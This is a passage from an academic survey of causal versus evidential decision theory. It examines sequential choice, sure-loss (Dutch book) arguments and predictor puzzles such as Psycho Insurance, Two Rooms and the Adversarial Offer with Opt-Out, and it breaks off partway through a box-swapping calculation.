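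Some relatives of the consistency principle are much less plausible for a causalist. One says that if a plan maximises expected utility, each of its acts must also do so when the agent comes to perform it. Schwarz objects that a plan may maximise causal expected utility only as long as the agent doesn't expect to follow it. For example, two-boxing and betting against the predictor is the best plan for someone who thinks she will one-box. After she has two-boxed, she can hardly still think so, and the bet no longer looks good. This objection is fair, but Ahmed's case is still somewhat strange, because the best plan there includes a bet against the predictor whatever the agent expects to do.

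A more popular requirement is that once an agent has carried out the first part of a choosable plan, the rest of it should still be choosable. Schwarz proves that permissive CDT meets this requirement. If a plan is at least as good as every alternative, given that the agent will follow it, then it is at least as good as the alternatives that begin the same way, and those are the only ones she has left. Schwarz uses a case called Two Buttons to show that best-equilibrium CDT doesn't meet the requirement. The agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and an infallible predictor has wired the buttons according to his prediction.

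| Plan | Both predicted | Only the first predicted | Only the second predicted | Neither predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press both | $10 | $12 | $10 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $0 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $0 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Press neither | $0 | $15 | $0 | $0 |

The only stable plan is to press both buttons. She can't settle on pressing only the first, because she would then know that pressing neither would pay $15. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes stable. Stopping is worth $12, while pressing the second button is worth $10. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she should therefore abandon the plan halfway through, and as with the coin, she does better by abandoning it.

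Permissive CDT does better, but Schwarz's proof that its choosable plans are implementable needs some further assumptions. The main one is that the agent knows what she would choose after each act now open to her. Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes a case in which she doesn't know this. Behind a door on the left is a transparent box containing $7. Behind a door on the right are a black box and a white box, and she may take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which one she would take if she went in, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which one she would take.

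She plans to go left and take the $7. Planning to go right and take a particular box, black or white, is worth only $5 to her, since she thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $10. But if she went right, she would choose one of the boxes, the psychologist would have foreseen which, and she would almost certainly get $10. So her plan maximises expected utility even though its first step doesn't. The conflict disappears if she may also adopt a plan that leaves the choice of box open, so it may result more from requiring plans to specify every choice than from causal reasoning.

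According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), critics have accused both CDT and EDT of dynamic inconsistency, and the assumptions about belief behind the accusation would imply that every decision theory satisfying a certain pair of attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent. In Newcomb Insurance, however, the evidential agent is consistent. She would plan at the outset to one-box and bet that the predictor was right, and at each stage she still wants to follow that plan.

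## Psycho Insurance, where the button and the bet add up to a sure loss

In Newcomb Insurance, the causal agent gets less than she could have had, though she may still finish ahead. In chapter 8 of the same book, Ahmed presents Psycho Insurance, a case in which she can end up with a sure loss. The name recalls the philosopher Andy Egan's 2007 example of a button that kills all psychopaths. Weirich explains that pressing Egan's button has higher causal expected utility for an agent who is confident that he isn't a psychopath, although only a psychopath would press it.

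In Ahmed's case, pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor predicted that she would press it, and wins her $1 if he predicted that she wouldn't. Not pressing it costs nothing. Before she learns what he predicted, she may also bet that he was right. The bet pays her $0.50 if he was and costs her $1.50 if he wasn't.

| Plan | Pressing predicted | Not pressing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Press, take the bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
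| Press, refuse the bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, take the bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, refuse the bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet insures someone who presses the button against the predictor having foreseen it, but taking the bet and pressing guarantees her a loss of 50 cents. If the predictor foresaw that she would press, she loses $1 on the button and wins 50 cents on the bet. If he didn't, she wins $1 on the button and loses $1.50 on the bet.

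Subtracting $75 from every payoff in Newcomb Insurance and dividing by 100 gives the payoffs here, with pressing in place of two-boxing and taking the bet in place of betting on the predictor. The $25 that a two-boxer was sure to get becomes a sure loss of 50 cents. This rescaling doesn't change what CDT or EDT recommends.

### From the bet back to the button

If the agent thinks that the predictor was right with probability *r*, the bet is worth

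0.50r − 1.50(1 − r) = 2r − 1.50

so she should take it whenever *r* is above 0.75. As in Newcomb Insurance, both theories agree about the bet.

Now let *p* be her credence, before she acts, that the predictor foresaw her pressing. If she knows that she will take the bet, then

U(press) = −0.50

U(don't press) = −1.50p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 − 2p

and she presses if *p* is above one half. Suppose it is 0.7. Pressing is then worth −$0.50 and not pressing −$0.90.

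Taken alone, the button is a bad gamble for her, worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −40 cents. She presses it because she expects to bet on the predictor later, and she thinks leaving the button alone would probably make him wrong. She would do better to leave the button alone and then refuse the bet, but she foresees that she wouldn't refuse it.

Weirich has the causal agent leave the button alone and take the bet, while Schwarz reports Ahmed as arguing that she may press and take the bet. Both are right, for different values of *p*. Weirich's agent thinks that the predictor probably foresaw her not pressing, so she expects to win 50 cents. Her plan is causally dominated, because pressing and refusing the bet would have paid 50 cents more whatever he foresaw. The agent who presses also follows a dominated plan, since neither pressing nor betting would have left her 50 cents better off. So Ahmed can accuse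 a causal agent of following a dominated plan whatever she believes at the start, but of accepting a sure loss only if her *p* is above one half.

As in Newcomb Insurance, the first accusation also applies to an evidential agent. But if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, she avoids the sure loss by leaving the button alone and taking the bet, which is worth 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 1.50, or 30 cents.

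Weirich's earlier reply was that dominance need not apply to sequences of choices. He adds that this is especially so when the earlier choices are evidence about the states that determine the outcomes of the later ones. This describes the case well, since leaving the button alone is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, which makes the bet attractive. The reply is less reassuring for an agent who presses, because she has given up 50 cents for nothing and knew beforehand that she would.

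An agent without foresight can also lose money. Ahmed considers "myopic" agents, who select the best whole plan and perform its first act without asking whether they will carry out the rest. The best plan for such an agent always refuses the bet, so she presses if *p* is below one half. After pressing, she trusts the predictor, takes the bet after all and loses 50 cents. Neal describes the same reversal in Newcomb Insurance, where myopic and foresighted agents with the same initial beliefs make opposite first choices. He objects that the myopic choice is unstable. It is unstable here too, because *p* rises as the agent becomes inclined to press, which makes pressing look worse.

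### Whether this is a Dutch book

Ahmed calls the case a diachronic Dutch book against CDT. An agent with a *p* of 0.7 accepts each deal when it is offered, and together they cost her 50 cents whatever the prediction was.

The bookie needn't know more than the agent does, as in Rabinowicz's (2014) description of exploitation. He needn't know what the predictor foresaw, and the predictor needn't be reliable, provided that the agent trusts the predictor. The bookie does need to know, as the agent herself does, that she is inclined to press the button, because someone who takes the bet and doesn't press will win 50 cents from him whenever the prediction is right.

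The case differs from a textbook Dutch book because her credences are consistent at every moment. They change between the two deals, when she learns what she has done. When she evaluates the button with a *p* of 0.7, she gives a bet placed after pressing a 70 per cent chance of winning, which makes it worth −10 cents. Once she has pressed, she is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw it, and the bet is worth almost 50 cents to her.

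How much the sure loss adds to Ahmed's argument is debatable, since CDT attaches no special importance to zero. A causalist who can accept getting $25 instead of a certain $75 in Newcomb Insurance has the same grounds for accepting the loss here. But the better alternative is more obvious in Psycho Insurance, because the agent could have avoided the loss by doing nothing, whereas getting the $75 in Newcomb Insurance required betting against a predictor she trusted.

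### Beliefs before and after deliberation

Schwarz objects that Ahmed doesn't say whether *p* is the agent's credence when she starts to deliberate or when she finishes. If she starts at 0.7, she shouldn't stay there, because her opinion about the prediction depends on her opinion about what she will do. If she becomes convinced that she should not press the button, *p* will fall towards zero.

Without the bet, she could not settle on either act. If she were certain that she would press, she would expect pressing to lose her a dollar and would rather not press. If she were certain that she wouldn't, she would expect pressing to win her a dollar. The bet changes this because it rewards her for doing what the predictor foresaw. Schwarz supposes that the predictor is almost infallible and can foresee how indecision will end. Three states of mind then appear to be equilibria.

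| State of mind | What she expects to get | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of pressing | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Evenly undecided | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Certain of not pressing | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |

In the middle row, an undecided agent expects the predictor to have foreseen whichever act she performs, so she has an even chance of losing or winning 50 cents. When she evaluates either act directly, she holds fixed her divided opinion about the prediction, and that opinion gives the bet only an even chance of winning.

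Best-equilibrium CDT requires her to leave the button alone and take the bet, so she avoids the loss whatever she believed at the start. Permissive CDT seems to allow all three states. If she follows it, she may decide to press and lose 50 cents for certain, or stay undecided and lose it half the time. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version.

His reply needs the best-equilibrium rule, because ordinary causal deliberation won't bring *p* down from 0.7. At 0.7, pressing looks 40 cents better than not pressing, so on Skyrms's account of deliberation the agent becomes more and more inclined to press, until she is certain that she will. *Back to ratificationism?* raises the general worry that Skyrms's model can lead to a poor outcome when some equilibria are better than others. On Armendt's unadorned CDT, an agent who stopped deliberating at 0.7 would also press.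 To avoid the loss, she has to compare the equilibria and go straight to the best one, even if her present beliefs favour pressing.

Neal wonders whether a decision that depends on initial beliefs is really stable. An agent who reflects on her deliberations will notice that her decision depended on a first impression she may have given little thought. Neal thinks first impressions shouldn't settle the matter, and probably wouldn't. He doesn't pursue the point because he considers Newcomb Insurance impossible to set up without science fiction. An agent can also notice that a belief is poorly supported without learning which belief should replace it.

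Permissive CDT may allow more than three states. In Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria*, a state of indecision is stable if no act is preferable to it. By that test, every degree of indecision is stable here. If the agent is 70 per cent inclined to press, she expects

0.7 × (−0.50) + 0.3 × 0.50 = −0.20

from staying as she is. This is better than the −$0.50 she would expect from pressing and the −$0.90 from not pressing, so she has no reason to lean further either way. Skyrms's model moves her because it values her indecision at the average of the two acts, −$0.62. In Dicing with Death, a predictor who could foresee how indecision would end made it worth less than the average of the acts. Here he makes it worth more. A permissive agent could therefore keep her initial credence of 0.7 throughout her deliberation and go on to lose 50 cents seven times in ten.

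### Would she still have taken the bet?

Schwarz also suggests a way for permissive CDT to avoid the loss. Suppose the agent is certain that she will press and that the predictor foresaw it. Her decision is stable only if leaving the button alone would have been worse. According to the table, it would have cost her $1.50, but this assumes that she would still have taken the bet. If she had left the button alone while still believing he had predicted she would press, she would have known that he was wrong. She would have refused the bet and finished with $0. So pressing would not be ratifiable, and even permissive CDT would not let her choose it.

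So whether her decision is stable depends on what she would have believed about the prediction if she had done something she was certain she wouldn't do. Schwarz leans towards saying that she would have kept her old belief about it. He supports this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you enjoy discovering that you were wrong about something you were sure of, and value that at $2,000. You are about to take both boxes, certain that the opaque one is empty. If taking only that box would have convinced you that it held a million, you would have had a $2,000 surprise on opening it. That would have been better than the $1,000 you are about to get, so taking both boxes would be irrational.

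The example may not persuade someone who holds the opposite view. If taking one box would give you an experience worth $2,000, a causal decision theorist should tell you to take one box. There is also a causal argument that the agent in Psycho Insurance would have gone on trusting the predictor. Her act can't affect what he foresaw, but it can affect what she later believes he foresaw. If she saw herself leave the button alone, she might well conclude that he had expected this, take the bet and lose $1.50. Perhaps it depends on how she would have come to leave the button alone. If she had changed her mind after more thought, she could suppose that a good predictor had foreseen it, but she would have less reason to suppose so if her hand had slipped.

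The same difficulty affects sophisticated choice in general. When a sophisticated agent works out what she would do at the last choice point, she usually assumes that she will be rational there, will know that she is rational, and will have kept all her evidence. Schwarz points out that she can't simply assume this about a choice point she would reach only by acting irrationally. Backward-induction arguments in game theory face the same problem, because players must work out how an opponent would respond to a move that no rational player would make.

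To connect plans with their individual steps, Schwarz also assumes that if the agent is certain that she will press and then bet, she is certain that she would bet if she pressed. He considers even this debatable, and it doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves open what she would do if she didn't press.

His suggestion also creates a problem for best-equilibrium CDT because, as in Newcomb Insurance, it makes both first choices unstable, including the one that wins the agent 50 cents. A causalist can't combine the two defences, because best-equilibrium CDT yields the 50-cent gain only if the agent would have kept trusting the predictor, and permissive CDT avoids endorsing the loss only if she wouldn't have.

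If neither act is ratifiable, the agent may still end up pressing, through whatever process breaks the tie. Once she has pressed, she will be confident that the predictor foresaw it, so she will take the bet. She will then lose 50 cents, even though CDT did not recommend pressing.

### Choosing the button and the bet together

Ahmed also suggests that CDT violates the requirement that an acceptable plan remain acceptable once the agent has carried out its first part. Both plans that include the bet are dominated, so he assumes that a causal agent who could choose a whole plan would choose one that refuses the bet. But at the second stage, she wants to take it.

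Schwarz denies that the agent could settle on either plan that refuses the bet, because those plans are as unstable as the choice about the button is without the bet. When the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end, her only equilibrium is to be evenly undecided between the two dominated plans. Both plans include the bet, so she has settled on taking it, and she does take it when the time comes. No plan is choosable, so the requirement about choosable plans holds trivially.

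This spares her the inconsistency, but the result is odd because she is undecided between two plans, each of which would pay 50 cents less than some other plan whatever the predictor foresaw. The equilibrium also depends on a tie, since she expects exactly $0 both from her indecision and from each plan that refuses the bet.

If the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, she should instead be undecided between the two plans that refuse the bet. But if she decides to leave the button alone when she faces it as a separate choice, she will want to take the bet. Schwarz doesn't consider this a serious problem, because leaving the button alone and refusing the bet is never the best plan according to CDT. He would be worried if it were the best plan and CDT then required her to take the bet. In a later discussion of Psycho Insurance, he says that the plan stops being acceptable only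 after the agent has irrationally carried out its first stage.

Things change if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts so accurately that she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Neal analyses Newcomb Insurance on this assumption, supposing also that the simulated agent cares about what the real one gets. He finds that the only ratifiable plan is to one-box and bet on the predictor. The equivalent plan in Psycho Insurance is to leave the button alone and take the bet. Suppose the agent is certain she will follow this plan, but considers pressing the button and refusing the bet instead. If she is real, she will win a dollar. If she is simulated, she will cause the predictor to expect pressing, and the real agent, who leaves the button alone and takes the bet, will lose $1.50. If she is equally likely to be either, she expects to lose 25 cents by switching and to gain 50 cents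 by keeping to her plan.

A causal agent in this position escapes the loss because her choice may affect the prediction, a possibility Ahmed's case rules out. Neal himself doubts that any simulation could be accurate enough when her decision is unstable, since tiny errors could grow as she changes her mind.

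## Paying to avoid one's own next choice

In Psycho Insurance, a causal agent loses 50 cents for certain, but only if she starts out thinking that the predictor probably foresaw her pressing. A bookmaker might profit more dependably from Death in Damascus, where a city looks much safer to the agent before he has settled on it than afterwards. The bookmaker could sell him a bet at the earlier valuation and buy it back at the later one.

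Demski (2019), in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, describes a scheme of this kind. Death is a perfect predictor. The man may add a side bet to whichever city he chooses, paying 1 unit of utility to receive 3 if he survives. Right after he acts, before he learns anything more, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 units in return for his agreeing to pay 3 if he survives.

While he is choosing, the man gives at least one city an even chance or better of being safe. If he goes there, the side bet is worth at least

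½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5

so he takes it. Once he has acted, he is sure that Death has foreseen where he will be. He expects never to have to hand over the 3 units, so he accepts the 0.5. The two promises of 3 units cancel out, and he ends up 0.5 worse off whether he lives or dies.

Foresight could protect him. If the bookmaker makes the second offer only to people who hold the bet, a man who knows that he will sell is comparing a loss of 0.5 with no loss at all, and he refuses the bet. Demski closes this escape by having the bookmaker make the second offer to everyone. The man knows that he will accept it whether or not he holds the bet. Without the bet he would owe 3 units if he survived, so in his present opinion he would be left with at most

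0.5 − ½ × 3 = −1

He buys the bet because it limits his loss to 0.5. He is insuring himself against his own later decision, although that decision isn't obviously the bad one. If Death never makes a mistake, a man who refuses the bet and accepts the second offer collects 0.5 and pays nothing back.

Demski concludes that causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act the agent has some chance of performing. One reader of the post doubted that side bets could establish this in general. Suppose an agent would take a certain path only if a cosmic ray had hit her, so taking it would be terrible news. A bet generous enough to make her choose the path would give her an ordinary reason to take it, so taking it would no longer suggest a cosmic ray. Demski answers by keeping the bets too small to affect what she does. The difficulty doesn't arise in the Damascus case, because the man can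 attach the same bet to either city.

### A fee on Monday

Oesterheld and Conitzer reverse the order, putting the fee before the bad deal. In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is due to face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday, on the usual terms. On Monday she offers to cancel it if he pays her 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

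The buyer could turn down both offers and lose nothing. But a causal buyer knows on Monday that if he keeps his 20 cents he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which. He can't yet perform that purchase, so he treats it like any other uncertain event and uses everything he believes about how it is connected with the prediction. Whichever box he ends up with, he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller foresaw it and left the box empty. So

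U(refuse the fee) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

U(pay the fee) = −0.20

and he pays.

On Monday he would pay up to 25 cents to be kept away from the boxes. If he reached Tuesday anyway, the purchase would be his present act, and at least one box would look worth 50 cents more than its price. He would then need to be offered at least 50 cents to walk away.

The seller doesn't have to be a perfect predictor to make this loss certain. She is wrong about a quarter of his purchases, but a buyer who pays the fee never buys a box, so her errors don't affect his loss. She also doesn't need him to start with any particular opinion about the prediction, as the bookmaker does in Psycho Insurance. Any buyer who is sure that he will choose a box on Tuesday, and who trusts her record, will pay.

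His decision to pay on Monday is hard to fault. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent who followed EDT on Monday, but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, would pay too. The seller agrees with his valuation. She makes an average of 25 cents on a sale and only 20 from the fee, so if she expects him to buy a box, she hopes that he will refuse to pay. A buyer who follows EDT on both days doesn't pay, but only because he expects to buy nothing on Tuesday. The fee is worth paying because of the purchase that CDT would recommend on Tuesday, and a causalist who thinks that purchase is rational has to explain why a rational agent would pay to avoid making it.

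### Two rooms

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, turns this difficulty into a formal objection. His case, Two Rooms, builds on the Frustrater. An agent must enter one of two rooms. In one she gets $35. In the other she faces the Frustrater and may take either an envelope, which she knows contains $40, or one of two boxes, which together hold $100.

Suppose an agent knows that some option in one decision would give her a certain sum, while every option in another decision would give her less. Spencer argues that a rational agent always prefers to face the first decision, and he calls this the Guaranteed Principle. Its rationale is that extra options can't make a decision worse for someone who is sure to choose well among them. The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly. For example, someone with a brain lesion that makes her pick the worst option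 may sensibly avoid having many options.

A causal agent violates the principle. She knows that she will take a box if she faces the Frustrater, and if he is almost infallible she expects it to be empty. The Frustrater's room is then worth about nothing to her, so she takes the $35. She also does so with a less reliable Frustrater. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that one box holds all the money, and thinks that in that case she has a one in five chance of picking it. If each box holds $50 instead, she gets $50 whichever she picks. The room is worth

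0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

which is still less than $35.

Spencer doesn't blame her for taking the $35, since she would probably leave the other room with less. He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box when she could have the envelope. He says a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own dispositions to choose.

If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, taking either one has a causal value of $50. Oddly, though, entering a room where she will certainly take one of them is worth about nothing. The evidential value (V) of entering the room can't be lower than the V of everything she might do there, because it is an average of those Vs, weighted by how likely she is to do each thing.

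The calculation assumes that the Frustrater would have foreseen the agent's choice of box just as reliably if she had expected to take the $35 but entered the other room instead. An editor suggested a rival view to Spencer, on which she should imagine herself as equally likely to take either box, whatever they contain. The Frustrater's room is then worth $50 to someone certain she will avoid it and nothing to someone certain she will enter it, so she can't settle on either room. She is indifferent between them when she is 30 per cent confident that she will enter the Frustrater's. Spencer answers that indifference also violates his principle, which requires her to prefer the Frustrater's room.

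This rival view would help the buyer in the Opt-Out rather more. If *c* is his credence that he will refuse the fee, refusing is worth

−0.25c + 0.50(1 − c) = 0.50 − 0.75c

and paying 20 cents looks better only when *c* is above about 0.93. He would reach equilibrium while nearly certain that he will keep his 20 cents. He would then almost certainly go on to buy a box, so he would have exchanged a small certain loss for a slightly larger expected one.

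Solomon thinks that Two Rooms poses no extra problem for a risk-averse causalist. Someone who is cautious enough to take the envelope expects to get $40 from the Frustrater's room, so she has no reason to avoid it. Likewise, a buyer who is too cautious to buy a box on Tuesday won't pay anything on Monday. But risk aversion makes matters worse for him if the seller raises the prize enough to tempt him. Suppose that he has the risk function r(p) = p², that the prize is $4.20, and that the seller is right 80 per cent of the time. On Tuesday at least one box will look worth $1.05 or more, so he will buy it. On Monday he gives the box he will buy only a 20 per cent chance of holding the prize, and so values the purchase at

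4.20 × 0.04 − 1 = −0.832

He would pay 83 cents to avoid it, while a risk-neutral buyer would pay at most 16.

### Whether the two days call for different answers

A causalist may object that we shouldn't expect decisions at different times to agree, because the agent has a different perspective at each. Some such disagreement seems harmless. Suppose that, before the predictor has examined her, a causal agent learns that she will face Newcomb's problem. If she commits to one-boxing now, she will cause him to expect it. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, she expects $990,000 if she commits and only $11,000 if she doesn't, because she knows that she would then take both boxes. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the commitment.

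Most decision theorists don't think this counts against CDT. A commitment she made before the predictor examined her could affect what went into the box, but nothing she does afterwards can.

Evidential agents will also pay to avoid their own next choice when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Before she looks, an evidential agent will pay to commit to taking only the box that may hold the million, because committing is evidence that the million is there. After she has looked, her choice tells her nothing more about the contents, so without a commitment she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be hypocritical of her to criticise causal agents for changing their minds.

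But they deny that this defence covers the Opt-Out. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent's perspective changes when she loses her influence over the opaque box, and with transparent boxes, the evidential agent's perspective changes when she sees what they contain. In the Opt-Out, by contrast, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence it on Monday or Tuesday, and he learns nothing about it overnight. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, his valuation changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones. They add that people who defend an inconsistency over time often argue that it doesn't lead to a Dutch book, but this one does.

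The causalist can answer that the arrival of the choice matters, because on Tuesday the buyer can pick a box, whereas on Monday he could only predict which one he would pick. CDT is built on this distinction, so dismissing it as an accident of the theory would be unfair. Still, on Monday he thought that being able to pick a box would cost him 25 cents on average, and he has learned nothing since to suggest he was wrong.

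DiGiovanni defends a more general form of the reply in *Against dynamic consistency*, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, your earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers, just as you and other people are. When they have different evidence, neither has a perspective that the other should defer to. This fits the transparent boxes well. In the Opt-Out, however, the buyer has the same evidence about the boxes on Tuesday as on Monday and wants the same money, so it is harder to see what his two selves could reasonably disagree about.

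Spencer tests the idea by treating an agent's earlier and later selves as players in a game. He thinks the defence succeeds in a variation on Newcomb Insurance that he calls Ahmed's Insurance. The transparent box now holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and a debt of $50 if he foresaw two-boxing. The agent then bets for or against the predictor on the same terms as before. Suppose she initially considers the two predictions equally likely and thinks the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Each cell below gives the causal value of the sequence to her earlier self, then to her later self.

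| | Later self bets on the predictor | Later self bets against him |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self one-boxes | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self two-boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

Whatever the other self does, the earlier self does better by two-boxing and the later self does better by betting on the predictor. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because between them they are certain to lose $15 when they could have been certain to gain $25. The two selves value the same sequences differently because the later one knows how many boxes the earlier one took. Spencer sees nothing irrational in either choice, so he doesn't think a sure loss over a sequence is enough to refute CDT.

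Two Rooms doesn't have this structure. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, her earlier and later selves both assign $50 to entering the Frustrater's room and taking box A, $50 to entering it and taking box B, $40 to entering it and taking the envelope, and $35 to entering the other room. Both therefore rank every sequence in the Frustrater's room above the $35, yet the earlier self takes the $35.

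We can make the same comparison for the Opt-Out. On both days, a buyer with evenly divided credences values refusing the fee and buying either box at 50 cents, turning down both offers at 0, and paying the fee at −20 cents. He can object that this leaves out his real worry on Monday, that he will probably choose the empty box. But if that worry justifies spending 20 cents, it is hard to see why he should ignore it when he is about to choose.

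Oesterheld and Conitzer are cautious about judging a decision theory by its performance over several choices, and they think this needs more research. They note that someone who refuses to consider such cases still has to deal with the one-day offer. A causalist who distrusts all Dutch book arguments has a further difficulty, since some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are of that kind.

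### Choosing by policy

If the sure loss arises because the buyer's Monday and Tuesday choices conflict, one remedy is to make a single decision for both days. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday, but a theory could require him to act on Tuesday as he would have bound himself to act. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this idea policy-CDT, because the agent evaluates whole policies, or plans. The buyer has four: pay the fee, or refuse it and then buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Refusing the fee and buying nothing leaves him 20 cents better off than paying the fee, whatever the seller predicted. So policy-CDT never recommends paying the fee, and the buyer avoids the Dutch book.

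He may not be any better off, depending on when he compares the policies. If he does so on Monday morning, a day after the prediction, he holds his opinion about the prediction fixed and values one of the policies of buying a box at 50 cents or more. He therefore keeps his 20 cents and buys the box, and the seller expects to make 25 cents from him instead of 20. If he had compared the policies on Saturday, before she made her prediction, he would have expected to lose 25 cents by buying a box and nothing by not buying, so he would have kept all his money.

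So the result depends on when he compares the policies. In the one-day offer, he makes only one decision, and the seller has already made her prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that policy-CDT then gives the same advice as ordinary CDT, so he buys a box and expects to regret it.

Spencer considers a similar repair for Two Rooms. If the agent could choose a whole sequence at once, she would value one of the sequences ending in a box at $50 or more, so she would enter the Frustrater's room, as the Guaranteed Principle requires. She would then be giving up $35 for a box that is almost certainly empty. Spencer rejects the repair because he doesn't think anyone can choose a whole sequence at once. Someone standing outside the rooms can choose which to enter, but she can't yet choose what to take.

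Another approach is to judge each act partly by the value of what will follow it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter 2015) extends both theories to agents who act repeatedly. It finds one natural version of CDT but two of EDT, because an evidential agent may treat either her next act or her whole future policy as evidence. The paper calculates the value of a policy recursively, adding the immediate payoff of each act to the value of the rest of the policy once the agent has performed that act. If the buyer works backwards in this way, he gives Tuesday's purchase the causal value it will have for him on Tuesday, and so expects to gain at least 50 cents by refusing the fee. He therefore keeps his 20 cents, but only because on Monday he already values the purchase as optimistically as he will on Tuesday.

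Policy-CDT has to specify the moment from which the agent compares policies, and Oesterheld and Conitzer use an example with a peppermint to show how awkward this is. Suppose the theory requires an agent to follow the policy she would have liked to commit to before the first decision in the sequence. On Thursday she decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday the predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Before Thursday's decision, she would have liked to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would have influenced what the predictor found on Friday. So on Saturday she takes one box. If nobody had offered her a peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes.

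A causalist will find it hard to accept that the peppermint matters. One could avoid the problem by always comparing policies from a much earlier time, such as the beginning of the agent's life. But the agent would then one-box whenever the predictor examined her after that time, and two-boxing is the choice that causalists most want to defend. Policy-CDT violates what the philosopher Edward McClennen calls separability, because its recommendation in a given situation depends on which decisions the agent faced before, or could have faced.

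Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays 20 cents to keep her husband away from the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know what policy-CDT should recommend to the couple. If each spouse has a separate policy, his covers only Tuesday's choice, so he would buy a box and she still has reason to pay. If they share one policy, policy-CDT needs a criterion for when two people's decisions belong to the same policy. Wanting the same thing can't be enough, because then any two people with a common goal would have to act on a joint policy, even if neither could influence what the other did.

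### Expecting to choose badly

Few people would criticise the wife, who can't control what her husband buys. Schwarz takes a similar view of the buyer who pays the fee himself. He thinks buying a box would be stupid, but it seems fine to him to pay 20 cents if you know that you are inclined to buy one. He disputes the claim that CDT recommends buying a box.

On Schwarz's version of CDT, if the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer stays undecided on Tuesday and expects to make 50 cents, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it with probability *k*, a buyer who expected to stay undecided would pay the fee once *k* was above about 0.73. If the seller is right 75 per cent of the time even about undecided buyers, this defence fails because Tuesday's problem has no equilibrium.

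Schwarz's two suggestions about such problems have different consequences for Monday's choice. If a causal agent is allowed to follow the intuition that buying nothing is better than buying a box, the buyer can expect to keep his dollar on Tuesday, and he should refuse the fee. If the norms of rationality neither permit nor forbid anything on Tuesday, he has to predict his choice without relying on them. Let *b* be his credence that he will buy a box. Refusing the fee is worth −0.25b, so he should pay if *b* is above 0.8. Two buyers who follow CDT could therefore make opposite choices on Monday because one knows he is more impulsive.

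Schwarz isn't sure how bad it would be if CDT recommended paying the fee to the more impulsive buyer. He would find it somewhat problematic if the theory licensed a series of choices that added up to a sure loss, but he doesn't think it does so here, because it doesn't license buying a box. A critic can reply that the buyer who pays the fee never buys a box, so his whole loss is the 20 cents that CDT does recommend spending.

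This reply isn't decisive, since every plausible theory recommends the fee to someone who will act foolishly on Tuesday. Spencer's principle also makes an exception for such people, but only if they expect to choose irrationally. If rationality forbids nothing on Tuesday, buying a box isn't irrational, and Schwarz can't excuse the fee by saying that it is. To do that, he needs a version of CDT on which the buyer should keep his dollar.

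## Paying 60 dollars to swap boxes

A causalist can defend the buyer's fee on Monday by pointing out that it prevents a foolish purchase. In the case Gallow describes in *Escaping the Cycle*, which Schwarz calls Utility Cycle With Switching, the agent pays a fee that prevents no such purchase. Gallow is an unorthodox causal decision theorist, and he thinks causalists should accept that their theory recommends paying.

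An agent takes one of three closed boxes, A, B or C. Before she opens it, she may pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has already filled the boxes based on which one he expected her to end up with after any swap. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100, which she must pay if she ends up with it, in the third. She knows all of this from the start. The table shows her total under each plan, with a column for each final box he could have predicted.

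| Plan | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A and keep it | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take A, swap it for B | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| Take B and keep it | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take B, swap it for C | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |
| Take C and keep it | −$100 | $100 | $0 |
| Take C, swap it for A | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |

Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and that she has taken A. She can now end up only with A or B, so she is sure that he predicted one of those two. Let *x* be her credence that she will keep A. Then

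U(keep) = 0 × x − 100(1 − x) = 100x − 100

U(swap) = 40x − 60(1 − x) = 100x − 60

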